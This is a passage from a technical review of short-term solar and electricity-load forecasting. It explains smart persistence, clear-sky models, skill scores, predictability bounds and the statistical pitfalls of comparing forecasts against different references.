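By contrast, a constant percentage error in the clear-sky model does not affect the forecast. If the model is 10% too high, the clear-sky values in the earlier example become 550 and 715, and the forecast is still 400/550 × 715 = 520. Only the ratio between the two clear-sky values matters. This may be one reason a simple model can be good enough. AIP's *When it comes to forecasting solar irradiance* (2020) reports that Dazhi Yang compared three clear-sky models and found that a more intricate one is not necessarily better for forecasting.

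Errors that change with the sun's height do not cancel. When the sun is 10 degrees above the horizon, its beam passes through almost six times as much air as when it is overhead, so a wrong estimate of haze distorts the early-morning clear-sky values most. A hill that shades the sensor at dawn has a similar effect, because the shadow lowers the index as cloud would and the next forecast comes out too low.

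Some clear-sky models are also unavailable when the forecaster needs them. McClear, which many researchers use, estimates clear-sky irradiance from data on aerosols, water vapour and ozone. Voyant, Despotovic and colleagues note that these data arrive two days late. A study that tests smart persistence with McClear therefore gives it better clear-sky values than a live forecaster would have had.

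Researchers usually leave low-sun hours out of their scores. Voyant and colleagues dropped readings with the sun less than 5 degrees above the horizon, and Marchesoni-Acland and Alonso-Suárez dropped those below 10 degrees. The stricter limit removes only about 1% of the year's solar energy, but at the equinox it excludes every reading from the first 52 minutes after sunrise. The first one-hour forecast that can be scored starts from a reading after that, so its target is almost two hours after sunrise. Readers can therefore learn little from published errors about how smart persistence performs in the early morning, when a grid operator still needs a forecast of how quickly solar output will rise.

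### Averaging the last few index values

A single index value may reflect a small cloud that soon passes. Suppose the last five 10-minute values are 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, and the clear-sky value at the target time is 650 W/m². Holding the last value gives a forecast of 195 W/m², while holding the five-value average of 0.78 gives 507 W/m². The average is much more accurate if the cloud was small, but holding the last value is much more accurate if the cloud was the edge of a large bank.

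Some authors use "smart persistence" only for this average. Marchesoni-Acland and Alonso-Suárez list several competing definitions. One is to hold the last index value, and another is to average as many values as the horizon has steps. Their own version averages the last n values and chooses the best n separately for each horizon. They call the version that holds only the last value "persistence", so a paper's "persistence" may already include the correction for the sun's position.

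They tried many values of n at their seven South American sites, for horizons up to eight hours. The best n grew with the horizon, but more slowly. The table gives RMSE as a percentage of average irradiance.

| Horizon | Last index value | Best average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 20.9 | 20.5 |
| 30 minutes | 27.0 | 25.3 |
| 1 hour | 30.8 | 29.0 |
| 2 hours | 36.5 | 34.8 |
| 3 hours | 41.5 | 39.8 |
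| 4 hours 20 minutes | 47.3 | 44.5 |

Averaging reduced the one-hour error by about 6%. It also beat a regression on the last index value alone at horizons from 20 to 50 minutes, but by at most 1.3%. Marchesoni-Acland and Alonso-Suárez chose each n using the same data on which they scored the forecasts, which slightly favours the average. They accepted this because they wanted a demanding benchmark, not a forecast for operators to use. They see little point in using any form of smart persistence as a benchmark beyond 4 hours 20 minutes, where climatology becomes more accurate.

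### Which simple method wins

Alonso-Suárez and colleagues compared the simple methods at four sites in the same region, using 2020 as the test year: smart persistence with the last index value, smart persistence with an average, climatology, and a combination of climatology and persistence with weights derived from the autocorrelation. They also tested a regression on the last five index values to measure how much a slightly more complex method could improve the forecast.

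| Data | Best simple method by RMSE | Best simple method by MAE |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly | The combination, at every horizon | Holding the last index value is competitive up to about 3 hours |
| 10-minute | The combination, with averaging about level for the first hour | Averaging, with the best n for each horizon |

The combination came very close to the five-value regression, so a researcher who scores a new model by RMSE can get a hard-to-beat reference from one reading, an average and an autocorrelation.

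Averaging did not improve hourly RMSE. It was no better than holding the last value at short horizons or climatology at long ones, probably because an hourly value already smooths out small clouds, and averaging it with earlier hours mostly adds old information.

The best number of values to average also depends on the error measure. In 10-minute data, using only the last value gave the lowest MAE one step ahead. For RMSE, Marchesoni-Acland and Alonso-Suárez found that averaging at least two values was better at every horizon. Like the combination, averaging produces fewer large errors but is somewhat less accurate in steady weather.

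The curves behind these results use weights fitted to 2020, the test year itself, for the combination and the regression. This gives both methods an unfair advantage over holding the last value, which needs no fitting. The advantage is probably small, since Alonso-Suárez and colleagues also fitted the weights to 2019 and found only slight differences.

### From irradiance to plant power

The same method works for a plant's output if the forecaster replaces clear-sky irradiance with clear-sky power, the output the plant would have under a cloudless sky. *SolarBench* (2026), a benchmark for short-term solar forecasts, describes two ways to estimate clear-sky power. The forecaster can simulate it from clear-sky irradiance and the plant's specifications, or fit a geometric curve to the plant's measured output on clear days.

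*SkyGPT* (2023), a study of solar forecasts based on synthetic sky videos, takes the second approach for a small array tilted 22.5 degrees and facing slightly west of south. Its formula multiplies a maximum irradiance of 1,000 W/m² by an effective panel area and the cosine of the angle between the sun and the line perpendicular to the panels. A fit to 12 clear days gave an effective area of 24.98 m², so the highest output the formula can give is about 25 kW.

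When the sun is 30 degrees above the horizon at a compass bearing of 120 degrees, the formula gives a clear-sky power of 13.7 kW. An hour later, with the sun at 40 degrees and a bearing of 135 degrees, it gives 18.5 kW. If the array produces 8 kW at the first time, its index is 0.58 and the forecast for the second is 10.8 kW. The panels' tilt and direction determine when output peaks, so a west-facing array can still be gaining power while irradiance on a horizontal sensor is falling.

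Sun and colleagues combined clear-sky curves for flat, tilted and sun-tracking panels into a curve that follows the top of each plant's past output, so they did not need to know the panels' orientation. They then adjusted the curve's height using the highest ratios of actual output to the curve from the previous 72 hours, to allow for panels or inverters that are out of service. The adjustment can go wrong after a long cloudy spell, which looks much like a partial outage.

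Plant power, unlike irradiance, can also fall because grid operators sometimes order plants to reduce their output. The index then drops under a clear sky as it would under cloud. During one month in late 2026, such limits affected 45% of the daytime forecasts that Sun and colleagues considered for Emerald, an Australian plant, but only 0.3% of those for another plant, New England. The researchers removed the affected cases before scoring. An operator who uses smart persistence live has to detect the limits, or the forecast will extend the reduced output past the time they end.

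They scored forecasts from 15 minutes to four hours ahead for eight Australian plants and ten Belgian provinces, over three periods between July and November 2026. They also tested a weighted combination of smart persistence and recent climatology, using the weights that minimised squared error in June. The table gives daytime errors as percentages of capacity.

| Period | MAE, smart persistence | MAE, combination | RMSE, smart persistence | RMSE, combination |
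|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 July to 30 August | 8.1 | 7.9 | 12.8 | 11.8 |
| 1 September to 18 October | 7.6 | 7.9 | 12.4 | 11.8 |
| 19 October to 19 November | 9.6 | 9.4 | 14.3 | 13.2 |

The combination had the lower RMSE in every period but the higher MAE in the second. This agrees with the South American irradiance results, where the combination was strongest on RMSE. Smart persistence also did better than a generic conversion of weather forecasts into power, which used no recent output and had an MAE of 12.4% to 14.2%. Part of that gap arises because the conversion assumed every plant had the same kind of fixed panels.

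### References without a clear-sky model

Without a good clear-sky model, a forecaster can estimate the daily cycle from past readings. Voyant, Banes and colleagues, for example, propose blending the last reading with yesterday's. The simplest version gives the last reading a weight of (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is again the correlation between departures at the two hours.

That weight leaves most of the sun's movement uncorrected. In the earlier example, the last reading was 400 W/m² and the outcome was 540. If yesterday's reading for the target hour was 600 and ρ is 0.8, the last reading gets a weight of 0.9 and the forecast is 420. This forecast misses by 120, compared with 140 for raw persistence and 20 for smart persistence.

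A better weight takes the size of the cycle step into account. Let s be the usual change between the two hours, and suppose departures have the same standard deviation σ at both hours and no correlation from one day to the next. The weight on the last reading that minimises the mean square error is then

σ²(1 + ρ) / (2σ² + s²)

This weight equals (1 + ρ)/2 when s is zero and falls as the cycle step grows. With σ = 100 and s = 150 W/m², the weight is 0.42 and the forecast in the example becomes 515. The table compares the expected errors under the same assumptions.

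| Forecast | RMSE (W/m²) |
|---|---|
| Raw persistence | 163 |
| Blend with a weight of 0.9 | 148 |
| Yesterday's reading | 141 |
| Blend with the best weight, 0.42 | 111 |
| Last reading plus the usual change | 63 |

Voyant, Banes and colleagues also give a weight for cyclical data, but their printed formula has s² in the numerator as well as the denominator. Minimising the squared error gives no s² in the numerator. The extra term raises the weight in this example to 0.95, so the blend gives the last reading the most weight when the sun's height is changing fastest.

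Their blends still did well on 100 artificial series, each made by multiplying a repeating daytime curve by smoothed random noise. The two versions for cyclical data had the lowest errors one and three steps ahead. At six steps, smart persistence was best, followed by seasonal persistence. Raw persistence was in the weakest group overall. Voyant, Banes and colleagues acknowledge that smart persistence can outperform the blends under favourable conditions. The blends are most useful when a forecaster has a few years of readings but no reliable clear-sky model.

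A regression can also learn the daily cycle from raw irradiance if it uses enough past readings. In the study of 76 Spanish stations, Voyant, Despotovic and colleagues fitted a regression that typically used 58 half-hourly values, or 29 hours of data. It ranked above smart persistence, the climatology-persistence combination and a shorter regression on the clear-sky index. But they had three years of readings from each station for fitting and validation, whereas smart persistence needs only the latest reading and a clear-sky curve.

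## Skill scores: measuring improvement over a reference forecast

Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, gives the general formula for a skill score:

S = (A_f − A_r) / (A_p − A_r)

A_f is the error of the forecast being tested, A_r is the error of the reference and A_p is the error of a perfect forecast, all computed with the same measure over the same period. The score is the improvement over the reference as a share of the largest improvement possible. A perfect forecast scores 1, a forecast that matches the reference scores 0, and a forecast worse than the reference has a negative score.

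If a perfect forecast always equals the outcome, A_p is zero and the formula shortens to

S = 1 − A_f / A_r

Khan and colleagues describe this short form, with RMSE as the error, as the usual skill score for solar forecasts. The coastal forecaster from the first section, with an RMSE of 110 W/m² against 160 for persistence, scores 0.31. The desert forecaster scores 0 because the forecast and persistence both have an RMSE of 40 W/m².

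### One forecast, three scores

If a model's RMSE is 0.9 times the reference's, its skill is 10% in RMSE terms. Its mean square error (MSE) is 0.9² = 0.81 times the reference's, so its skill is 19% in MSE terms. In general, an RMSE skill of s corresponds to an MSE skill of 2s − s², which is almost twice as large when s is small. Readers can't derive the MAE skill from either.

Suwandee and Suwanwimolkul (2026), in *Single-stage joint diffusion of sky images and clear-sky index*, show how far the scores can diverge. They tested irradiance forecasts up to 16 minutes ahead at an observatory near Paris. One method was SUNSET, a neural network that uses sky photographs and recent irradiance as input.

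| Error measure | Smart persistence | SUNSET | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE (W/m²) | 56.1 | 52.7 | 6% |
| RMSE (W/m²) | 127.4 | 97.6 | 23% |
| MSE (W²/m⁴) | 16,223 | 9,526 | 41% |

SUNSET mostly reduced the large misses, which squared-error measures weight much more heavily than small ones. Three other networks, which used only past irradiance as input, had RMSE skills of 11% to 13% but MAE skills of −1% to −8%. A paper could accurately describe them as better or worse than smart persistence, depending on which measure it used.

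Wheatcroft finds mean absolute error (MAE) skill the easiest to interpret. If the MAE falls from 4 to 3, the average miss is 25% smaller, whereas a 25% reduction in mean square error has no such simple meaning.

### The solar score of Marquez and Coimbra

The short form became popular in solar forecasting through papers that Ricardo Marquez and Carlos Coimbra published in the early 2010s, according to Liu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Predictability and forecast skill of solar irradiance over the contiguous United States*. Marquez and Coimbra defined skill as

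s = 1 − U / V

U, the uncertainty of the forecast, is the root mean square of the forecast errors after dividing each by the clear-sky irradiance at that moment. V, the variability of the solar resource, is the root mean square change in the clear-sky index from one step to the next.

The ratio implicitly compares a forecast with smart persistence, because the error of smart persistence divided by the clear-sky irradiance is exactly the change in the clear-sky index. For a one-step smart persistence forecast, U therefore equals V and the skill is zero.

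Most authors now use the ratio of two RMSEs in W/m² instead. The two versions can differ because dividing by clear-sky irradiance gives low-sun hours as much weight as midday. Here is an invented example with two forecasts:

| | Low sun | High sun |
|---|---|---|
| Clear-sky irradiance (W/m²) | 200 | 800 |
| Change in the clear-sky index | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Model's error in the index | 0.15 | 0.10 |
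| Smart persistence's error (W/m²) | 60 | 80 |
| Model's error (W/m²) | 30 | 80 |

The model is better only when the sun is low. Its skill is 43% by the U/V formula and 15% by the ratio of RMSEs. The 15% figure is more relevant to a grid operator, who has to replace missing megawatts.

### Theil's U, relative errors and scaled errors

Economists use similar ratios. *How Good Is a "Good" Forecast?*, an article for business forecasters, lists several, starting with the U statistic that Henri Theil published in 1966. U is the root mean square error of a forecast divided by that of a no-change forecast, with every error expressed as a fraction of the last observed value. A U below 1 means the forecast beat persistence, and 1 − U is a skill score. Dividing by the last value makes sense for prices but fails for a solar plant whose last reading was zero.

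The relative MAE is a model's MAE divided by the reference's MAE over the same forecasts, so it equals one minus the MAE skill. Armstrong and Collopy (1992), in *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods*, also discuss a cruder measure called Percent Better, the share of forecasts in which a method is more accurate than a random walk, the economists' term for persistence. Percent Better ignores the size of the errors, so a solar model could score 90% even if its error was only 1 W/m² smaller than persistence's in those forecasts and 200 W/m² larger in the other 10%, when clouds arrive.

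The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) is now common in machine learning papers. Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed it because the measures then in use could be infinite or undefined in ordinary situations. Its formula is

MASE = MAE of the forecast in the test period / MAE of one-step persistence in the training period

The denominator of the MASE is zero only if the training series never changes. It is the same for every model tested on the series, so the MASE ranks the models in the same order as the MAE.

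But 1 − MASE does not measure skill over persistence at the hours and horizon being forecast. On the cloudless equinox day from the previous section, raw persistence had a mean absolute error of 128 W/m² over the 12 daytime hours but only 64 over all 24, because it had no error at night. A model with a daytime MAE of 96 W/m² is 25% better than persistence during the hours that matter. If the training data consist of such days, nights included, the model's MASE is nevertheless 1.5, and a reader might conclude that it is 50% worse than persistence.

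The forecast horizon can also make MASE misleading. Suppose one-hour persistence misses a grid's load by 50 MW on average in the training data, and six-hour persistence misses it by 300 MW. A six-hour forecast with an MAE of 100 MW has a MASE of 2, because MASE divides by the one-hour error, even though the forecast's error is a third of six-hour persistence's. Some authors scale by seasonal persistence instead, which changes the denominator.

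### Scoring probabilistic forecasts

Some forecasts give a range of outcomes with probabilities. Forecasters usually score them with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which is lower for better forecasts and has the same units as the quantity being forecast. If X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast distribution and y is the outcome, then

CRPS = average of |X − y| − ½ × average of |X − X′|

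The first term penalises distance from the outcome, and the second reduces that penalty when the forecast is spread out. Suppose a forecaster gives equal chances to 200 W/m² (sun covered) and 700 W/m² (sun clear) under broken cloud. If the outcome is 700, the first term is 250 and the second is 125, so the CRPS is 125. It is also 125 if the outcome is 200. A single forecast of 450 W/m² has no spread, so its CRPS is its absolute error, which is 250 in both cases.

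The skill score is again one minus a ratio, here the forecast's CRPS divided by the reference's CRPS. The reference is often a persistence ensemble, which treats several recent readings as equally likely outcomes. If the last four values of the clear-sky index are 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.9, and the clear-sky irradiance at the target time is 650 W/m², the ensemble consists of 585, 520, 260 and 585 W/m². The Solar Forecast Arbiter, a forecast evaluation platform hosted by the research institute EPRI, uses a persistence ensemble as its hour-ahead probabilistic benchmark.

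Doubleday and colleagues found wide variation in how authors build these ensembles, and compared ten variants of six kinds of reference forecast in *Benchmark Probabilistic Solar Forecasts* (2020). Yang's *A universal benchmarking method for probabilistic solar irradiance forecasting* (2019) proposes an ensemble of every past value of the index for the same time of day. The CRPS of this ensemble doesn't depend on the horizon, so the ensemble is a form of climatology, despite having "persistence" in its name.

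A few studies use single-valued smart persistence as the reference, which favours any forecast that includes a range. Suwandee and Suwanwimolkul used this reference to score their model, which generates ten possible futures from sky images. Its RMSE skill was 18%, lower than SUNSET's 23%, but its CRPS skill was 34%, compared with 6% for SUNSET.

The range itself probably accounts for much of that 34%. *The added value of combining solar irradiance data and forecasts* (Lauret, Alonso-Suárez and colleagues, 2024) tested five probabilistic methods at eight European sites. From 15 minutes to two hours ahead, the CRPS of each method was 21% to 26% lower than the MAE of its own median, so each would show a skill of more than 20% over that median. A persistence ensemble is a fairer reference because it also gives a range.

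### Separating skill from predictability

The short form assumes that a perfect forecast would have no error. Wheatcroft objects that no weather forecaster could achieve this, because small errors in the measured state of the atmosphere grow even in a flawless model. Readers may therefore take a low score to mean that a forecast can be improved when it cannot. Wheatcroft would prefer to measure progress towards the best achievable forecast, but thinks that forecast's error cannot be known in practice.

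Liu and colleagues tried to estimate it. They distinguish three quantities:

- the short score, S* = 1 − A_f / A_r
- predictability, P = 1 − A_p / A_r, the highest short score that any forecast could reach
- true skill, S = (A_r − A_f) / (A_r − A_p), the share of the possible improvement that a forecast achieves

The short score equals true skill times predictability, S* = S × P. Suppose the reference forecast has an error of 100 W/m², the forecast being scored has an error of 80 W/m², and the best possible forecast has an error of 60 W/m². The forecast being scored has removed 20 of the 40 W/m² of error that any forecast could remove. The table compares this with a second site where the best possible error is 75 W/m².

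| | First site | Second site |
|---|---|---|
| Reference error (W/m²) | 100 | 100 |
| Forecast error (W/m²) | 80 | 80 |
| Best possible error (W/m²) | 60 | 75 |
| Short score | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Predictability | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| True skill | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The second forecaster came much closer to the best accuracy possible at its site, but both forecasters have the same short score. Liu and colleagues conclude that the short score is suitable for comparing models at the same place and time, but not for comparing results across sites or periods.

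### Mapping predictability over the United States

Liu and colleagues estimated both error bounds across the contiguous United States on a half-degree grid, using hourly data from 2019 and 2020.

Their reference was the climatology-persistence combination. They computed its RMSE from satellite-derived irradiance as

A_r = √((1 − ρ²) × V × C)

where ρ is the autocorrelation of the clear-sky index at the forecast horizon, V is the variance of the index and C is the mean square clear-sky irradiance. This is the combination's error from the earlier section on autocorrelation, converted from index units to W/m². They fitted a smooth curve to the autocorrelations so that they could calculate the error at any horizon.

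Liu and colleagues estimated the best possible error, A_p, using the model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The centre runs a control forecast and 50 others from slightly different starting conditions. If the model reproduced the atmosphere perfectly, the differences between these runs would show how much a small initial error grows. The mean square difference grew roughly linearly with the forecast horizon, so they fitted a line to it and used the line's square root as A_p.

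Predictability was higher at six hours than at one hour, and also higher than at one to three days. The reference error rises steeply during the first six hours and levels off within a day, while the weather model's runs diverge only slightly in the first six hours and continue to separate afterwards. With invented errors, the pattern looks like this:

| Horizon | Reference error (W/m²) | Best possible error (W/m²) | Predictability |
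|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 80 | 55 | 0.31 |
| 6 hours | 150 | 65 | 0.57 |
| 72 hours | 170 | 110 | 0.35 |

High predictability in this sense means that a good weather model could remove a large share of the reference's error, not that the forecast is easy. Sunny California is not always more predictable than cloudier states, because the reference and the weather model both have small errors there. *SolarBench* uses the word in nearly the opposite sense, treating higher persistence error as a sign of lower predictability. It reports correlations typically above 0.85 between persistence error and the errors of deep learning models across sites. Both findings can be true, since persistence error can indicate how large a model's error will be without indicating what share of the error a better model could remove.

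The choice of reference also explains why forecasting an hour ahead looks so unpromising. The climatology-persistence combination already uses the latest reading, which is most informative at short horizons. Liu and colleagues contrast their results with those of a 2021 study, in which the combination's improvement over climatology was largest at the shortest horizon and almost disappeared within a day. If climatology has an error of 125 W/m², the combination 100 and the best possible forecast 60, using the latest reading removes 20% of climatology's error. A perfect weather model could remove 40% of what remains, for a total reduction of 52%.

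### Why local forecasts may escape the bound

The low predictability at one hour results partly from how Liu and colleagues fitted their curves. They extrapolated the reference error to a horizon of zero, which gave 39 to 63 W/m² at 15 sample locations, and used the same value as the starting point for the best possible error. The two errors are therefore equal at that horizon, so predictability starts at zero and can only rise from there, regardless of atmospheric conditions.

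That starting value is meant to represent irreducible error. Liu and colleagues attribute it to measurement uncertainty, atmospheric processes too small for the model, and insufficient observations. But a forecaster can add observations, such as camera images showing a cloud that will cover the sun in ten minutes, even if the weather model's starting conditions omit it. Suwandee and Suwanwimolkul note that weather models are too coarse to resolve the individual clouds that matter at horizons of minutes to half an hour.

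The results of Lauret and colleagues suggest that weather models lack useful local information for longer than that. Smart persistence had the lowest MAE up to 45 minutes ahead, and forecasts that track cloud motion in satellite images had the lowest from 45 minutes to about three hours. ECMWF's forecast was best only at longer horizons. This shows that measurements from a single sensor or a satellite image can contain information about the next hour that the weather model does not have. It doesn't show that any method has beaten the bound, which describes an idealised version of the weather model and not its actual forecasts.

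If a camera-based forecast had an error of 50 W/m² in the first example above, its true skill would be (100 − 50)/(100 − 60) = 1.25. A score above 1 would mean that the estimate of the best possible error was too high. To check whether this happens, researchers would have to score camera or satellite forecasts at the same sites and hours for which they estimate the best possible error.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge part of this limitation. They describe P as the predictability of the weather model, and they expect extra observations to improve its short-range forecasts. They also call P an upper limit, because real weather models have flaws that their method ignores. This is correct for weather models, but a forecasting method that uses local observations could exceed the limit. At one hour, it is therefore safer to report the short score with the raw errors of the model and the reference.

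### Averages of ratios and small denominators

A study that covers several horizons can pool all the errors before dividing, or calculate a score for each horizon and average the scores. Suwandee and Suwanwimolkul pool the errors. *FarSky* (2026), a study of solar forecasts up to 30 minutes ahead, computes its metrics separately for each minute and then averages them. The two methods can lead to opposite conclusions, as in this invented case:

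| | 5 minutes ahead | 30 minutes ahead | Both horizons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence RMSE (W/m²) | 20 | 100 | 72 (pooled) |
| Model RMSE (W/m²) | 30 | 60 | 47 (pooled) |
| Skill | −50% | 40% | 34% pooled, −5% averaged |

The pooled score mainly reflects the longer horizon, where errors are larger. The averaged score gives the two horizons equal weight, so a loss of 10 W/m² at five minutes outweighs a gain of 40 W/m² at thirty minutes. Reporting a separate score for each horizon avoids the problem.

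Pooling errors across sites can also let a few sites dominate the result. Armstrong and Collopy cite a re-examination of a forecasting competition with 1,001 series, in which five series largely determined the RMSE rankings. The largest plants in a national solar study could have the same effect if errors are measured in megawatts.

Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, warn of a different problem: pooling places with different climates can create skill that isn't real. Suppose one plant averages 20 MW and another 80 MW, each with a standard deviation of 10 MW. A forecaster who always predicts each plant's own average has an RMSE of 10 MW. If the reference is the two plants' joint average of 50 MW, its RMSE is 31.6 MW, and the forecaster's skill is 68% despite using no information about the weather. Persistence avoids this error because each plant's last reading reflects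 its usual level.

Averaging ratios has its own bias. If a model's MAE is twice that of persistence at one site and half at another, the average ratio is 1.25, giving a skill of −25%. Swapping the model and the reference also gives −25%, so each forecast appears worse than the other. The geometric mean of the ratios is 1 whichever forecast is the reference.

Skill scores are most distorted when the reference error is close to zero. Under a steady clear sky, persistence might miss by 2 W/m² and a model by 6, which gives a skill of −200% even though no operator would notice the difference. If the model scores 30% in each of nine other hours, its average over the ten is only 7%. Liu and colleagues point out that even excellent forecasts have skill near or slightly below zero in clear or fully overcast periods, because persistence leaves so little error to remove. The same problem arises when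 a household's electricity meter readings barely change overnight.

### Sampling error and overlapping forecasts

A skill score from a finite test is also uncertain, and slightly biased. Wheatcroft considers two equally good forecasts whose errors are independent and follow the same bell curve. The true skill of one over the other is zero, but the average MSE skill over many tests of N forecasts each is

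1 − N / (N − 2)

The bias is −10% for 22 forecasts and −2% for 102. It arises because ratios average asymmetrically, just as 2 and ½ average to more than 1. The bias is probably smaller in practice, because a model and persistence tend to have large errors at the same times, which makes the ratio of their errors more stable. Wheatcroft recommends testing the difference between the two forecasts' errors, which is unbiased.

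The Diebold–Mariano test, published in 1995, does this. For each forecast, the researcher subtracts the reference's loss (its absolute or squared error, for example) from the model's. The test statistic is the average difference divided by its standard error. If the N differences have a standard deviation s and are correlated with one another, the standard error is

s × √(F / N), with F = 1 + 2(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … )

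where ρ₁ is the correlation between neighbouring differences, ρ₂ the correlation two steps apart, and so on. The original test counts correlations up to one step short of the horizon.

This correction matters when forecasts overlap. Six-hour forecasts issued at 09:00 and 10:00 share five hours of weather, so an unexpected bank of cloud can cause errors in both. Suppose that over 1,000 such hourly forecasts, a model's absolute error averages 2 W/m² less than persistence's, and the differences have a standard deviation of 30 W/m². If the forecasts were independent, the improvement would be 2.1 standard errors, usually enough to call it significant. If the correlation between differences instead falls linearly from 1 to 0 as the gap between issue times grows to six hours, the variance of the mean difference is six times as large (F = 6), and the improvement is only 0.9 standard errors.

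*A note on the Mean Absolute Scaled Error* (Franses, 2015) shows that scaled errors suit the Diebold–Mariano test, while several other measures lack the statistical properties it requires. For two forecasts of a single series, scaling divides every difference by the same constant, so the test result does not change.

Weather can also remain similar for longer than the forecast horizon. A block bootstrap allows for this by resampling whole stretches of time. Suwandee and Suwanwimolkul had 1,998 forecast sequences of eight steps each, but the sequences came from only 40 days. They drew 40 days at random, allowing repeats, and recalculated every score. They did this 5,000 times.

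| Score | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE, smart persistence (W/m²) | 127.4 | 88.7 to 159.6 |
| RMSE, SUNSET (W/m²) | 97.6 | 72.7 to 119.2 |
| RMSE skill, SUNSET | 23% | 17% to 27% |
| MAE skill, SUNSET | 6% | −6% to 13% |

The RMSE skill is clearly positive even though the two RMSE intervals overlap widely, because both methods do badly on days with broken cloud. Having many such days in the sample raises both errors but changes their ratio much less. The interval for MAE skill includes zero, so these 40 days do not establish that SUNSET's typical error is smaller than smart persistence's.

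These intervals account only for uncertainty from the choice of test days. Retraining a neural network from a different random start also changes its score. For Suwandee and Suwanwimolkul's own model, three training runs differed by up to 1.1 W/m² in RMSE, and regenerating the forecasts with different random numbers changed the RMSE by 1.3 W/m², or about one percentage point of skill.

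## How the choice of reference changes the reported skill

Suppose a model forecasts irradiance an hour ahead with an RMSE of 95 W/m². Over the same hours, raw persistence has an RMSE of 150 W/m², and smart persistence, which corrects for the sun's position, has an RMSE of 100 W/m². The model's skill is 1 − 95/150 = 37% against raw persistence and 1 − 95/100 = 5% against smart persistence. The model's RMSE is 55 W/m² lower than raw persistence's, but smart persistence achieves 50 W/m² of that reduction without any training.

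A weak reference can make a model look skillful when it is less accurate than a stronger reference. For example, a model with an RMSE of 110 W/m² can have a skill of 27% against raw persistence and still be less accurate than smart persistence.

The choice also matters among good references. The table shows the skill of a forecast with an RMSE of 20% of average irradiance, measured against four of the simple forecasts from Voyant and colleagues. The neural network they cite for Ajaccio has roughly the same RMSE.

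| Reference | RMSE of the reference (%) | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| Climatology | 70.6 | 72% |
| Persistence of the clear-sky index | 22.1 | 10% |
| Climatology-persistence combination | 21.3 | 6% |
| Average of four simple forecasts | 20.5 | 2% |

### The case for the most accurate simple forecast

Murphy wrote in 1992 that forecasters generally agreed the reference should be the most accurate naive method. Meteorologists had known for more than 30 years when climatology beats persistence, and that a weighted average of the two beats both. Murphy was surprised that this knowledge had so little effect on practice, and expected the scores of many operational weather forecasts to fall if forecasters used the weighted average as the reference.

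Switching the reference from persistence to a combination of persistence and climatology lowers a model's skill score. For a stationary series, the size of the drop depends on the autocorrelation r. At r = 0.5, if the series has a standard deviation of 10 MW, a model with an RMSE of 8 MW has a skill of 20% against persistence or climatology alone but only 8% against the combination. At r = 0.95, the switch barely changes the score.

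"All papers claim superiority, which is clearly not possible," Dazhi Yang said of solar forecasting in AIP Publishing's *New Standard of Reference for Assessing Solar Forecast Proposed* (2019). Yang's *Standard of reference in operational day-ahead deterministic solar forecasting* (2019) compared climatology, persistence and their combination on a year of hourly day-ahead forecasts for 32 sites around the world, and recommended the combination as the reference.

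A year later, 33 researchers endorsed the same reference, with RMSE as the error measure, in *Verification of deterministic solar forecasts* (Yang, Alessandrini and colleagues, 2020). They included Carlos Coimbra, whose earlier skill score implicitly uses smart persistence as its reference. The group wrote that a standard score would allow comparisons across places and periods "with appropriate caveats". Liu and colleagues later added one such caveat by showing that the same score can mean different things at sites with different predictability.

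According to AIP Publishing, Yang found that the combination was the best reference for assessing a forecast's reliability. For assessing how well a forecast distinguishes one situation from another, Yang preferred a form of persistence that allows for hourly changes in the weather. Yang suggested that the field may not have agreed on a reference because findings like these depend on what is being assessed.

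### The case for a common reference that needs no fitting

EUMeTrain's *Skill Scores*, a training page for weather forecasters, describes the standard forecast as one that usually takes no effort or knowledge to prepare. The combination of climatology and persistence takes more preparation, because it needs an average and an autocorrelation estimated from past data. A new plant has no such data, and two researchers who use different years will get different references for the same test hours.

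The most accurate simple forecast also changes over time. Voyant and colleagues point out that simple methods can improve, and recommend combining several of them. If researchers always adopted the latest reference, a skill of 5% in one paper would not be comparable with 5% in a paper from a few years earlier.

The strongest reference also depends on the error measure. Persistence of the clear-sky index an hour ahead at Ajaccio would have a skill of 14% by MAE and −4% by RMSE when scored against the combination. A study that reports MAE skill against the combination therefore risks presenting a forecast that only repeats the last index value as an improvement.

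Authors can avoid choosing between these positions by reporting the raw errors of persistence, smart persistence and the combination alongside the model's, so that readers can calculate whichever score they prefer.

The choice of reference affects how good a forecasting service looks. In *The Potential Impact of Using Persistence as a Reference Forecast* (2008), Mittermaier, of Britain's Met Office, compared chance and persistence as references and concluded that persistence is the harder test. The comparison used invented scenarios and the office's 2006 forecasts of precipitation, cloud cover and visibility. In an earlier conference abstract, *The impact of using persistence as a reference on forecast skill* (2007), Mittermaier argued that an expensive weather model should be shown to add value over a forecast that tomorrow will be like today, even if this makes the model look less impressive.

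Persistence has a drawback as a reference because its accuracy varies with the weather. Suppose a model has an RMSE of 80 W/m² in two successive months. If persistence has an RMSE of 90 W/m² in the first month, when the weather is settled, and 130 W/m² in the second, when it is changeable, the model's skill rises from 11% to 38% although its error has not changed.

### Changing only the reference for load forecasts

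ChandraMohan (2026), in *How Seasonal Reference Choice Changes the Apparent Gains of Chronos Models*, held a set of electricity load forecasts fixed and changed only the reference. The forecasts came from Chronos-Bolt and Chronos-2, two time-series foundation models pretrained on many unrelated series. ChandraMohan gave them up to 2,048 hours of past load and did not train them further.

The study used eight hourly series: three zones of the Moroccan city of Tetouan, three Portuguese meters, regional demand in the Australian state of Victoria, and one French household. ChandraMohan tested each series in four windows, one per quarter. Each window had 42 days for choosing a reference, a one-week gap, and 42 days for testing. Missing readings ruled out two of the household's windows, which left 30 cases for forecasts of the next 24 hours and 30 for forecasts of the next 168 hours.

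There were four candidate references:

- daily persistence
- weekly persistence
- a hybrid that copies last week for Saturdays, Sundays and Mondays, and the last observed day otherwise
- a weighted average of daily and weekly persistence

In each case, ChandraMohan selected the candidate with the lowest MAE in the first 42 days and kept it for the test. A model's win counted as clear only if it was favoured by both 95% bootstrap intervals, which came from resampling the test period in one-week and two-week blocks respectively.

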